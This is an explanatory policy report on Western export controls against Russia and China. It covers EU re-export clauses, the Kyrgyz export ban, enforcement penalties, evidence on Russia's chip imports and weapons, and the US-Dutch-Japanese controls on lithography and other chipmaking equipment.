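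EU sanctions do not apply extraterritorially, so they do not normally bind a Turkish company that resells a European machine to Russia. In December 2023 the EU tried to close this gap through private contracts.

Since 20 March 2024, Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014 has required EU exporters selling certain goods to buyers outside the EU and its partner countries to include a contract term forbidding re-export to Russia or for use in Russia. The goods include aviation parts, firearms and items on the Common High Priority List. The contract must provide adequate remedies for a breach, such as a financial penalty or the right to cancel. An exporter that learns of a breach must inform its national authority.

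The clause gives honest buyers a reason to check their own customers, but it does little to deter a front company, which can sign it and disappear before the exporter discovers the resale. In June 2024 the EU therefore adopted rules that put more of the burden on exporters. Since December 2024, those selling high-priority goods have had to assess and document the risk that the goods will end up in Russia. EU parent companies must also make their best efforts to ensure that foreign subsidiaries do not undermine the sanctions. This partly closes the gap for separate subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

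Exporters that cancelled suspicious orders also risked being sued by the customer for failing to deliver. The April 2026 regulation extended the EU's protection against such claims to those brought by customers in third countries outside the partner group. It also clarified that the duty to report to the authorities covers attempted circumvention and suspicious transactions.

### The ban on certain exports to Kyrgyzstan

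The EU can also stop exports of particular goods to an entire third country. It created this power, known as the anti-circumvention tool, in June 2023. Freedom for Eurasia quotes Article 12f of Regulation 833/2014 as allowing the Council to use it against countries at "continuing and particularly high risk of being used for circumvention". The EU presented it as a last resort, for use after diplomacy and the listing of individual companies had failed.

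For almost three years, the EU did not use its power to restrict exports to third countries through which goods reach Russia. On 23 April 2026 it applied the power to Kyrgyzstan, the only country it appears to have restricted in this way. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision 2014/512/CFSP concerning restrictive measures* (2026), Kyrgyz imports of high-priority goods from the EU in the first ten months of 2025 were almost 800 per cent above their pre-war level, and Kyrgyz exports of such goods to Russia were 1,200 per cent above it. The Council also found that Kyrgyzstan had not taken sufficient measures despite repeated requests from the EU's sanctions envoy and technical talks with EU officials.

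The EU's decision to ban certain exports to Kyrgyzstan covers two customs codes. One is for metal machining centres, which arms factories use to make precision parts, and the other is for equipment that transmits voice and data, which Russia can use in field communications and drones. This is narrower than the ban the Council of the EU described in its announcement, which covered "any computer numerical control machine and radios". The decision does not cover chips, so an EU exporter can still sell them to a Kyrgyz buyer under the ordinary rules, including the re-export clause.

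Kyrgyzstan's foreign ministry expressed regret on 27 April and pointed to its continuing negotiations with the EU, according to Fergana's *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards* (2026). An economist quoted by Akchabar, a Kyrgyz financial news site, had warned that the tool could also harm domestic manufacturers. The Commission denies that the tool amounts to sanctions against Kyrgyzstan.

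The ban binds only EU exporters, so Kyrgyz companies can still buy comparable Chinese machines. A trader could also order European ones through a neighbouring country. The threat of similar treatment may therefore matter more than the ban. In July 2026 the EU created a comparable power to ban dealings with all of a third country's crypto-asset services.

### Penalties in the EU, the UK and the United States

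The three sides also punish violations differently.

| | EU | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale by a foreign buyer | Exporter must forbid it by contract for certain goods | No general duty to include such a clause | US rules can apply directly to the resale |
| Enforcement | National authorities of 27 member states | Trade sanctions office and customs authority | BIS, Treasury and Justice Department |
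| Maximum penalty | Varies by country; for serious offences by companies, at least 5 per cent of turnover or €40 million | Civil: £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is higher | Civil export penalty: about $374,000 (2025) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher; criminal: up to 20 years in prison |

The UK created the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI) on 10 October 2024, within its Department for Business and Trade. The office can fine British companies and citizens for providing sanctioned services or supplying sanctioned goods that never pass through the UK. It does not have to prove they knew they were breaking the law. Banks and law firms must report suspected breaches to it. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax and customs authority, still handles goods that cross the British border and investigates criminal cases.

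In May 2025 HMRC announced that an exporter, which it did not name, had paid about £1.16 million to settle breaches of the Russia sanctions. British settlements of this kind show other exporters what a breach can cost but little about how it happened.

American cases usually produce a detailed public record. In one, Nikolay Goltsev, a Russian-Canadian, ordered electronics from US manufacturers through two companies in Brooklyn. He and his partners sent them to intermediaries in Turkey, China, the UAE and other countries, who forwarded them to Russia. Prosecutors valued the shipments at about $7 million and linked some of the components to Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine. A court sentenced Goltsev to 40 months in prison in January 2025.

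The same month, Haas Automation, a Californian manufacturer of machine tools, agreed to pay BIS and the Treasury about $2.5 million in total over parts and services that had reached restricted companies, including some in Russia's arms industry. US authorities could thus punish both a deliberate smuggler and an established manufacturer with poor checks, but many of the traders in third countries are beyond the reach of American courts and regulators.

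In the EU, penalties depended on the member state. A 2024 directive gave governments until May 2025 to make serious sanctions violations a crime. It set minimum levels for the maximum penalties but did not create a common enforcement agency. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) found that differences between national authorities still allowed "forum-shopping", in which a company chooses the country with the most lenient practice. The auditors judged the sanctions largely effective at stopping direct exports of the goods that Russia's military needs most, but were more critical of the results against circumvention. The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026) adds that member states used the systems for sharing information unevenly.

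### What changed from January 2025

The second Trump administration kept the main US export controls on Russia but put less effort into extending them. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture, which had enforced sanctions and export restrictions on Russia. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) calls BIS "relatively inactive" for most of the period from January 2025 to June 2026. BIS added 143 organisations to the Entity List in 2025, for all countries and reasons, and none in the first half of 2026. In April 2026 alone, the EU added 60 to its list of companies supporting Russia's military industry.

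BIS continued to impose large fines, but the main ones concerned China. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials in February 2026 over chipmaking equipment. In June 2026 the German company Bosch received a penalty of about $36 million for sales to Huawei. The firm covers only a selection of cases, so Russia investigations may have continued. BIS received $44 million more for enforcement in the 2026 budget year, which could pay for Russia cases if the administration wanted to pursue them.

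The United States continued to impose some sanctions on Russia. On 22 October 2025 the Treasury sanctioned the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil, a week after the UK did. But it had not joined the EU and the UK when they lowered their price cap on Russian oil earlier that year. During the Iran war in 2026 it waived sanctions on Russian oil already at sea. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia* lists the waiver as one reason Russia could sell its oil at a higher price.

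McDermott Will & Schulte's *EU & UK sanctions update, Q3 2025* (2025) reports that the EU and the UK coordinated more closely, including on circumvention through third countries. In September 2025 the UK sanctioned suppliers of electronics and other military inputs, some of them in China and Turkey. Its sanctions of 15 October focused on oil.

The EU has had trouble acting quickly because all 27 governments must agree. Opposition from Hungary, Austria and Slovakia delayed its October 2025 package for weeks, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2025). The draft decision containing the Kyrgyz export ban was dated 27 February 2026, and the EU adopted it eight weeks later. The Commission has since moved to adding names on a rolling basis between the larger packages. In October 2026 the EU listed almost 1,600 people and organisations in Russia's military industry and its supply chains, its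 largest set of listings so far (EEAS's *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings* (2026)). On 23 November the Commission proposed another package, aimed at targets including banks, crypto, oil refineries and ships, according to Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions package* (2026).

At least one of the joint forums continued after the change of administration in Washington. The European Commission's *Statement on the sixth Sanctions Coordinators Forum* (2025) lists the United States among the participants on 28 October 2025, along with the UK, Japan, South Korea and others. It is unclear whether the E5 has held another annual conference since September 2024, or whether the G7 sub-working group still meets.

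## What the controls did to Russia's imports of chips

Russia kept importing chips after February 2022 and probably spent more on them than before the war. It paid higher prices for many controlled goods, and Russian companies that had relied on Western supplies lost sales, but Russia's arms factories kept building missiles with foreign chips. Researchers disagree about the size of these effects, partly because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022.

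### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers use three substitutes for the missing statistics.

| Data | What researchers can measure | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror statistics (what other countries report exporting to Russia) | Value and weight of declared exports, by customs code | Smuggling, false declarations and sales from countries that do not report, such as the UAE |
| Russian customs records from unofficial channels | Individual shipments, with the seller, brand and country of origin | Most imports from Russia's customs union partners, and many shipments after 2023 |
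| Parts from captured or destroyed weapons | Which foreign components Russia uses | How many Russia imported, by what route and often when |

Nobody can observe what Russia would have imported without the controls. The war increased the army's need for chips, so a simple comparison with 2021 may understate the effect. Economists try to correct for this with difference-in-differences. They compare imports of restricted and unrestricted goods before and after the invasion, and attribute to the controls only the additional fall in restricted goods.

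### How much arrived

An early count suggested that the controls had barely reduced Russia's supply. In January 2024 the KSE Institute and the Yermak-McFaul group, an international working group on sanctions, put Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion for the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent below the level before the sanctions. In May 2024 Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, in *How to Leverage the Financial System for Strengthening Export Controls on Russia?*, put the total for all of 2023 at $12.5 billion. By then the Common High Priority List had grown from 45 codes to 50, so the two totals may not be comparable.

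Two years later, mirror statistics seemed to show a much larger effect. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a KSE Institute report by Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (April 2026), found that imports of goods on the list had fallen by more than half in value for an extended period. Direct exports from coalition countries had almost stopped, and China supplied about 75 per cent of what Russia still bought.

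Chips appeared to be especially hard to replace. Before the war, Russia bought most of its chips on the list from the Netherlands, for about $20 million a month in 2021. These purchases jumped to $63 million that December, apparently because Russia was building a stockpile. Hong Kong later became the largest supplier, but its recorded sales hardly made up for the loss of the Dutch ones.

The April report warned that mirror statistics undercount Russia's imports. KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (October 2026) estimates the gap by combining the official figures with records of individual import transactions. On this basis, imports of listed goods in 2023 may have matched or exceeded their pre-war level before falling in 2024. Official statistics show Hong Kong's exports of these goods to Russia falling by more than half after the invasion, but they may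 actually have roughly doubled. KSE puts the possible undercount at $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for China, compared with less than $1 billion for the coalition countries.

Chips account for almost all of the Chinese gap. They are also the only category on the list whose estimated imports have consistently exceeded pre-war levels. Mirror statistics were therefore most misleading for the goods that the coalition most wanted to stop. However, the new estimates are in dollars, so higher prices may explain part of the increase. The estimates for 2024 and later are also less certain than those for 2023, because the unofficial customs records have become less complete.

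Few of these chips are likely to be advanced AI processors. The Finnish public broadcaster Yle found customs records of at least $108 million of Nvidia hardware reaching Russia since February 2022, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). Even if all of it had arrived in 2023, it would have been less than 1 per cent of that year's $12.5 billion.

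Economists have found a clearer reduction across a much broader range of goods. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, matched the bans of 35 countries, covering about 6,000 product codes, with Russian customs records up to December 2023. They treated each product from each country as a separate import, so a ban on a German machine did not count as a ban on the same machine from China. Imports subject to a ban fell by 55 per cent relative to other imports. Russia then bought far more of the same products from countries such as China and Turkey, which made up for about half of the loss. Total imports of the sanctioned products fell by 27 per cent relative to other products.

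That figure is an average over everything from electronics to industrial machinery. If chips were easier to reroute than most goods, it is compatible with KSE's finding that chip imports rose.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, studied similar customs records by brand instead of country. This let them track Western-branded goods made in China, which may never pass through a Western country. Direct trade in Western brands fell by around 70 per cent after March 2022. For industrial and dual-use goods, sales through intermediaries in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the loss by 2023. Russian buyers replaced another 20 to 40 per cent by switching to brands from neutral countries.

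Some of the fall in imports came from companies' own decisions rather than the law. Chupilkin and colleagues found that imports dropped furthest for brands whose owners had announced they were leaving Russia. But intermediaries also gained the largest share of the trade in those brands, so the withdrawals were only partly effective.

The two studies disagree about how Russia adapted. Egorov and colleagues attributed the growth in imports from friendly countries almost entirely to rerouting, and found that about two-thirds of it consisted of goods made in the sanctioning countries. Chupilkin and colleagues found at least as much switching to other brands as rerouting. This matters for policy because coalition governments can try to stop the resale of their own companies' goods but have much less influence over a Chinese manufacturer selling its own product.

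The evidence on chips points mainly to rerouting. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the July edition of the KSE report, found that Hong Kong, rather than mainland China, had replaced the coalition's sales of processors and other integrated circuits. This suggests that Russia was still buying mostly coalition chips, through a re-export centre. By contrast, Chinese suppliers had taken over almost the whole market for static converters, a type of power electronics, by 2023.

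Results also differ between products. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) estimates that non-sanctioning countries fully made up the loss for a third of sanctioned products, and for two-thirds of those it classes as strategic. These shares count products regardless of their value, so Russia did not necessarily recover two-thirds of its strategic imports.

### Trade through neighbouring states

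Much of the early concern about evasion focused on Russia's neighbours. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) used monthly data to compare EU exports to Russia with those to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Exports to Russia dropped sharply after March 2022, while exports to the three neighbours rose. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, with which all three economists were affiliated, described the possible evasion as limited in scale (Usov, *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*).

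A later version of the study describes a second, simpler way to get goods into Russia. An exporter declares goods for Kazakhstan, for example, and sends them by road across Russia, but they never reach Kazakhstan. In *The Eurasian Roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov detected these shipments by looking for exports that the destination country had not recorded as imports. Mirror statistics on trade with Russia miss them because the exporting country records a sale to Kazakhstan.

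Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that coalition exports of high-priority goods had moved to these routes on a large scale. Network equipment was an exception, as shipments from Sweden, the United States and Latvia rose notably. Diversion through Hong Kong, Turkey or the UAE is harder to detect because these places legitimately import so much from the coalition.

US pressure sometimes quickly reduced Russia's imports through a third country. In a typical month of 2023, Russia bought about $1 million to $10 million of listed electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras from India. The figure had reached $137 million by August 2024, but fell to $7 million in September. In July, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to the Indian Banks' Association to warn it about such trade. Risinger and colleagues think the drop illustrates how powerful the threat of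 US financial sanctions could be. These figures do not show whether Russian buyers found the same goods elsewhere.

### What Russia paid

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola 2025), a study for the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), used other countries' export data to calculate the average price per unit of goods sold to Russia. It found that prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. Between 2021 and 2024, prices of export-controlled goods from China rose 87 per cent for Russian buyers and 9 per cent for buyers of similar goods elsewhere, The Moscow Times (2025) reported. Turkish suppliers raised their prices for sanctioned goods by 25 to 55 per cent relative to other exports, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

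Ball bearings, which are on the Common High Priority List, show how import value can recover while quantity stays lower. The value of Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings was 76 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2021, but the quantity was 13 per cent lower. The average price had roughly doubled, so import value alone would give a misleading picture of Russia's supply.

The same arithmetic applies to the KSE Institute's early finding that the value of imports of battlefield goods in 2023 was only 10 per cent below its previous level. If average prices had risen by 25 per cent, the quantity would have fallen by 28 per cent. If they had risen by 87 per cent, as BOFIT estimated for Chinese goods over a slightly longer period, the quantity would have fallen by about half.

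A senior Western official quoted by Charter97 (2025) argued that an 80 per cent price increase "almost halves" what Russia can buy. That is roughly correct if Russia's budget is fixed, since it would then buy 44 per cent less. But Russia can spend more on military goods by cutting other spending, and KSE's latest figures suggest that it did so for chips.

Estimates of how much extra Russia paid vary widely depending on which prices are compared. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300 per cent more for high-priority goods than China's other customers did. When they compared all of Russia's suppliers with the world market, the premium was below 50 per cent for most of the war. They warn that the results depend heavily on how researchers treat extreme values and combine different products. Russia also paid China a premium in 2021, so the controls cannot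 explain the whole difference.

Chips and basic electronics carried the smallest premiums on Chinese goods. The premium on computer-controlled machine tools was nearly 300 per cent in 2025, and these tools were the only category in which the official statistics showed Russia importing more than before the controls. The figures for chips are also less reliable, because they are based on the official statistics, which missed much of the trade.

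Customs codes are broad, so average prices can also rise because Russia buys more of the expensive products within a code. Chupilkin and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing brands within the same product and month. The price of Western-branded goods rose by about 25 per cent more than that of neutral brands, and the increase was larger for dual-use technology.

Customs data record when goods arrive but not when factories ordered them, so researchers have measured delays only indirectly. Imports of high-priority goods fell to well under half their earlier average immediately after the invasion, but supplies from China had recovered by late 2022. Intermediaries' share of the trade in Western brands began to rise in the second month after the sanctions and levelled off in mid-2023. The worst disruption therefore seems to have lasted months rather than years.

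Shortages of some chips have continued or returned. In October 2026, Russia was considering allowing parallel imports (imports without the manufacturer's consent) of Samsung and SK Hynix products again to ease a shortage of memory for data centres. Chen (2026), in *Russia considers reinstating parallel imports of Samsung, SK Hynix products*, notes that memory was scarce worldwide, so the controls were only part of the cause.

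### Effects on weapons production

In the first months of the war, researchers from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and their partners examined 27 captured Russian military systems, including cruise missiles and communications equipment, for the report *Silicon Lifeline* (August 2022). They found at least 450 different foreign-made components, of which 317 appeared to come from US companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). RUSI concluded that suitable government policies could make the war's damage to Russia's military capability permanent.

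The inspections showed that Russian weapons depended on foreign chips, but not that the new controls had failed. One missile contained a Texas Instruments chip dated 1988, pictured in the BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort*. Russia could have bought many of the other parts legally before the invasion. RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022) points out that many were also ordinary components of household goods such as microwave ovens, which were not under export control at the time.

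Later counts were larger. The 2024 study by KSE and the Yermak-McFaul group covered almost 2,800 foreign components, according to KSE Institute's *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production*. In July 2026, Chuang's *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia* reported a Ukrainian finding that about 90 per cent of the cruise missiles and drones used in Russian attacks contained Japanese parts. Most were civilian components that had come through third countries. Such percentages show how widespread the parts are, but not how many each weapon contains or whether any are chips.

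Production dates are more useful for judging the controls. In November 2026, YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* reported that a Geran-4 drone brought down over the Kyiv region contained American chips dated March 2026. If the dates are right, these chips could not have come from a pre-war stockpile, and they reached a Russian drone in combat within about eight months of being made, so Russia's supply routes can be fairly fast.

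According to the Ukrainian report *Росія повернулася до американських мікрочипів у виробництві ракет* (h.ua, 2026), Russian missile manufacturers switched to domestic chips in 2025, found their quality too low, and returned to American ones on a large scale in 2026. The report puts Russia's capacity in October 2026 at more than 200 missiles a month, including 110 ballistic missiles. Ukraine has an interest in persuading its partners to tighten controls, and outsiders cannot easily check these figures. If the report is accurate, Russia still needed foreign chips and could get enough to keep production going.

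Egorov and colleagues used company accounts to estimate the economic damage, which weapon inspections cannot show. They compared Russian companies that had imported the sanctioned goods before the war with companies that had not. The importers' revenue fell by 14 per cent relative to the others, and the effect lasted through 2022 and 2023. In science and technology the fall was about 20 per cent. Companies that had held military-related contracts also lost revenue.

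The annual value of the exposed companies' state contracts fell by 31 per cent relative to other companies, so extra government orders did not make up for their losses. Their competitors' gains did not offset the fall in sales either. These results make it harder to argue that Russian industry simply adapted. But they compare companies, so total arms production could still have grown, and the data end in 2023. No comparable study links the controls to the number of missiles or drones that Russia built.

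### Whether the controls worked

The argument that the controls failed is based on how many chips still reach Russia. KSE's latest estimates suggest that Russia spends more on imported chips than before the war, and recently made American chips are turning up in its weapons. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, write that Russia's military industry has been more resilient than most analysts expected in 2022, largely because China supplies machine tools, electronics and drone components. They want the EU to use China's access to European markets as leverage to stop this support, and they do not recommend giving up the controls.

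Other economists judge the controls by the costs they imposed on Russia. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, argues that sanctions limited the money and technology available for the war. Korhonen and Simola take the price increases as strong evidence that the sanctions limited Russia's access to the restricted goods. Egorov and colleagues provide the best support for this view, having found both lower imports and lower revenue after allowing for other wartime shocks.

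The two sides partly judge the controls against different aims. The controls have so far failed to stop Russia from building modern weapons, but there is good evidence that they made those weapons more expensive and Russian industry less productive, at least until the end of 2023. That evidence is stronger for industrial goods in general than for chips, which seem to have been easier to reroute and carried smaller premiums.

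The controls may have limited Russia's supply of chips even if its imports rose, because its arms factories needed far more chips in wartime. A country that needs twice as many chips as before but obtains only a fifth more is still short of them. To measure the shortage, researchers would need to know how many chips of each type Russia bought and how many its factories needed.

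## The agreement with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines

The Russia coalition needed dozens of governments because ordinary chips are sold almost everywhere. Few countries make advanced chipmaking machines, so the United States mainly needed cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan to restrict China's supply. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, and the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect between July and September of that year.

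### How lithography works

A lithography scanner shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the circuit pattern, and projects a reduced image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch away material, deposit new layers and clean the wafer. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, and each new pattern has to line up with the ones below it.

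CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* lists five kinds of lithography. The oldest, I-line, was widespread by the mid-1980s. Three kinds of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine followed: krypton fluoride, dry argon fluoride and, in the mid-2000s, argon fluoride immersion. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) is the newest.

An immersion DUV scanner uses the same light as a dry argon fluoride machine, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, but has a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water lets the lens focus light from a wider range of angles, so the scanner can print smaller details. The Dutch control order, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), calculates the smallest feature a machine can print as follows:

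smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the range of angles the lens can use. It is about 1.35 for an immersion scanner, which gives a resolution of 36 nanometres, and 0.93 for a good dry scanner, which gives 52. The Dutch limit is 45 nanometres, so the order covers immersion scanners but not dry ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list has the same limit but uses a factor of 0.35 instead of 0.25. This gives an immersion scanner a resolution of 50 nanometres, so it is not controlled.

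A factory can print finer details than these by splitting a dense pattern across several exposures, a method known as multiple patterning. Each exposure must line up precisely with the previous one, so the Dutch rules also cover overlay, the accuracy of that alignment. ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models are accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i fall between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, and most of the later disagreement was about these two models.

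### From the EUV refusals to the January 2023 understanding

The Dutch government stopped granting licences to export EUV machines to China in 2019, three years before the broad US controls. The first Trump administration had reportedly shown Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers of such sales. In October 2020 the Dutch defence ministry concluded in an internal memo that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The memo also mentions an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, according to CSIS.

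EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so the Dutch government needed no new law to refuse licences to export them. Immersion scanners were not on the list, and Russia could veto adding them.

The United States took a considerable risk by acting alone in October 2022, when it restricted 11 types of advanced chipmaking equipment that had no foreign substitute. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace this equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had seen little point in competing with the dominant American suppliers, but developing rival machines might become worthwhile if the Americans had to leave the Chinese market.

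Washington therefore wanted the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from replacing the American equipment, a practice known as backfilling, and to restrict exports of their own advanced lithography machines. CSIS's sources confirmed that the deal of late January 2023 included both commitments. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because details remained open.

The governments did not publish the terms, probably because they hoped to avoid Chinese retaliation. CSIS inferred from the companies' products, the US rules and Dutch law that the agreement most likely covered EUV and immersion lithography machines, which the later rules confirmed.

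Secrecy may have helped the three governments reach the agreement, but it also made the agreement harder to enforce. The members of the Russia coalition published their rules and issued joint statements, so outsiders could compare what each had promised with what it did. Nobody outside the three governments can make that comparison for the January 2023 understanding. Some of the changes may never become public, such as a Dutch decision to start refusing a certain kind of export license application.

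### The rules Japan and the Netherlands adopted

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the new controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* lists the letter's three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to prevent unwanted long-term dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The last two go well beyond the traditional purpose of such controls. The government based the rules on the public security clause in Article 9 of the EU regulation. CSIS had expected it to use the narrower provision on weapons of mass destruction.

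Japan published its draft on 31 March and the final rule on 23 May. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by a Japanese export control centre, says that the government had discussed the plan with allies and like-minded countries. From 23 July 2023 the rule required a licence for 23 types of equipment. Japan's trade ministry divides them by manufacturing step:

- deposition, which adds thin layers of material: 11
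- lithography: 4
- cleaning: 3
- etching: 3
- heat treatment: 1
- inspection: 1

The Dutch order, which took effect on 1 September 2023, was much shorter than Japan's because the Netherlands makes fewer kinds of machine. It covered advanced scanners, three types of deposition equipment, the thin films that protect EUV photomasks, and the machines that make those films. The Dutch government expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

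Neither government named China. Schreinemacher called the Dutch policy "country-neutral", and Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan did not have a particular country in mind. But according to Jiji Press's *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), Japan required individual licences for exports to China, while a simpler procedure applied to 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

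China objected to the agreement. Its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper in March 2023 that China "won't just swallow this". At the World Trade Organization, Chinese officials urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to formally notify the organization of their plans.

### Two older scanners under two governments

The Dutch order of 2023 covered the NXT:2000i and later models. ASML could still deliver some of them to China under licence until the end of that year. On 1 January 2024 the company said the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for shipping the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers (ASML, *Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024).

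Dutch export controls still did not cover the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 the United States restricted them on the grounds that they contained American parts. The restriction applied only to sales to a limited number of advanced factories. XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a repost of a Reuters story, reports that members of the Dutch parliament asked what the US move meant for Dutch sovereignty. ASML struggled to keep up with two licensing systems.

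Both governments had an interest in ending this arrangement. The US rule did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machine itself, so the Netherlands could take over licensing by adding the two models to its own list. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) added them from 7 September 2024, though the US regulation dates the Dutch control from 9 September. ASML has since applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export these models, as its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains.

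| ASML machines | Licence needed for China | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Dutch | Licences refused since 2019 |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | Dutch, since September 2023 | Orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero in 2024 |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | US, for some factories, from October 2023; Dutch since September 2024 | Orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 |
| Dry DUV | None under the Dutch equipment order | 64 per cent of the dry machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China |

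The transfer changed who decided on exports but did not necessarily stop sales. The new Dutch requirement covered every destination outside the EU, whereas the American one had covered only certain factories. But the Government of the Netherlands stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that officials would judge each application individually and that the measure was "not an export ban". It expected nine applications at first and then five a year. One licence can cover several machines, so these figures do not show how many scanners ASML could export.

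The older models are hard to regulate because factories use them for very different products. An NXT:1980i can make ordinary chips for cars or household appliances. With multiple patterning, the same machine can also make 7-nanometre-generation chips, although less efficiently and with more defects. ASML advertised one version as a cost-effective solution for advanced chips, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*.

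Officials can ban sales of the machine to the whole country, which would also cut off makers of ordinary chips, or they can judge each buyer, which works only if the buyer is honest about its plans. Schreinemacher favoured a narrow rule, saying in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) that the government had drafted the order as precisely as possible to avoid unnecessary disruption to global chip production.

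### Later additions

Japan revised its thresholds on 8 September 2024, a day after the Dutch change took effect. Japan's trade ministry said it had taken other countries' latest controls into account and wanted to ensure a level playing field. The revision changed seven entries on its list of 23 types of equipment. Japan also began to control certain electron microscopes for imaging chips and the technology for making the newest kind of transistor. Another amendment, covering critical and emerging technologies more generally, took effect on 28 May 2025.

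The Dutch extension of 2025 was larger. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), in force since 1 April 2025, added:

- inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, and tools that measure overlay
- seven more types of deposition equipment and two types of cleaning equipment
- software that optimises the patterns on DUV photomasks
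- equipment that increases the hourly output of a controlled scanner by at least 1 per cent

Without the last item, a Chinese factory that already owned an immersion scanner could have bought an upgrade and made more chips despite the controls on new machines.

In November 2025 some of the Dutch controls moved to the EU's common list, including those on the NXT:2000i and later models. The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i stayed on the national list, as did most of the tools added in April (Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025)). Dutch officials decide on ASML's export licence applications under either list.

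### How the three countries' rules compare

By 2025 the three countries controlled similar advanced machines. The main differences were in the treatment of everything else a chip factory needs.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | More than three dozen types of advanced tool for all of China; almost any equipment for advanced Chinese factories | Listed scanners and deposition, cleaning and inspection tools | 23 types from 2023, with later changes |
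| China named | Yes | No; applies to all exports outside the EU | No; applies to all destinations, with easier procedures for 42 |
| Review of applications | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced factories | Case by case | No presumption of denial |
| Servicing and parts | Licence needed for advanced factories, even for unlisted parts | Licence needed for specially designed parts, software and technology for listed machines | Licence needed for software and technology for listed machines |
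| Citizens' work | Licence needed to support advanced chip production in China | Restricted only for weapons and certain military uses | Restricted only for weapons of mass destruction |

Suppose a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List has one factory making 28-nanometre chips and another making more advanced 14-nanometre chips. It wants to buy an etching machine that is useful in both factories and does not meet the specifications on any country's control list. An American supplier can sell the machine to the 28-nanometre factory without a licence. The supplier needs a licence to sell it to the 14-nanometre factory, and BIS will normally refuse the application.

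A Japanese supplier with a comparable machine can generally sell to both factories, and Japanese engineers can install and maintain the machine. An American employee of the same company would need a US licence to work on it in the 14-nanometre factory.

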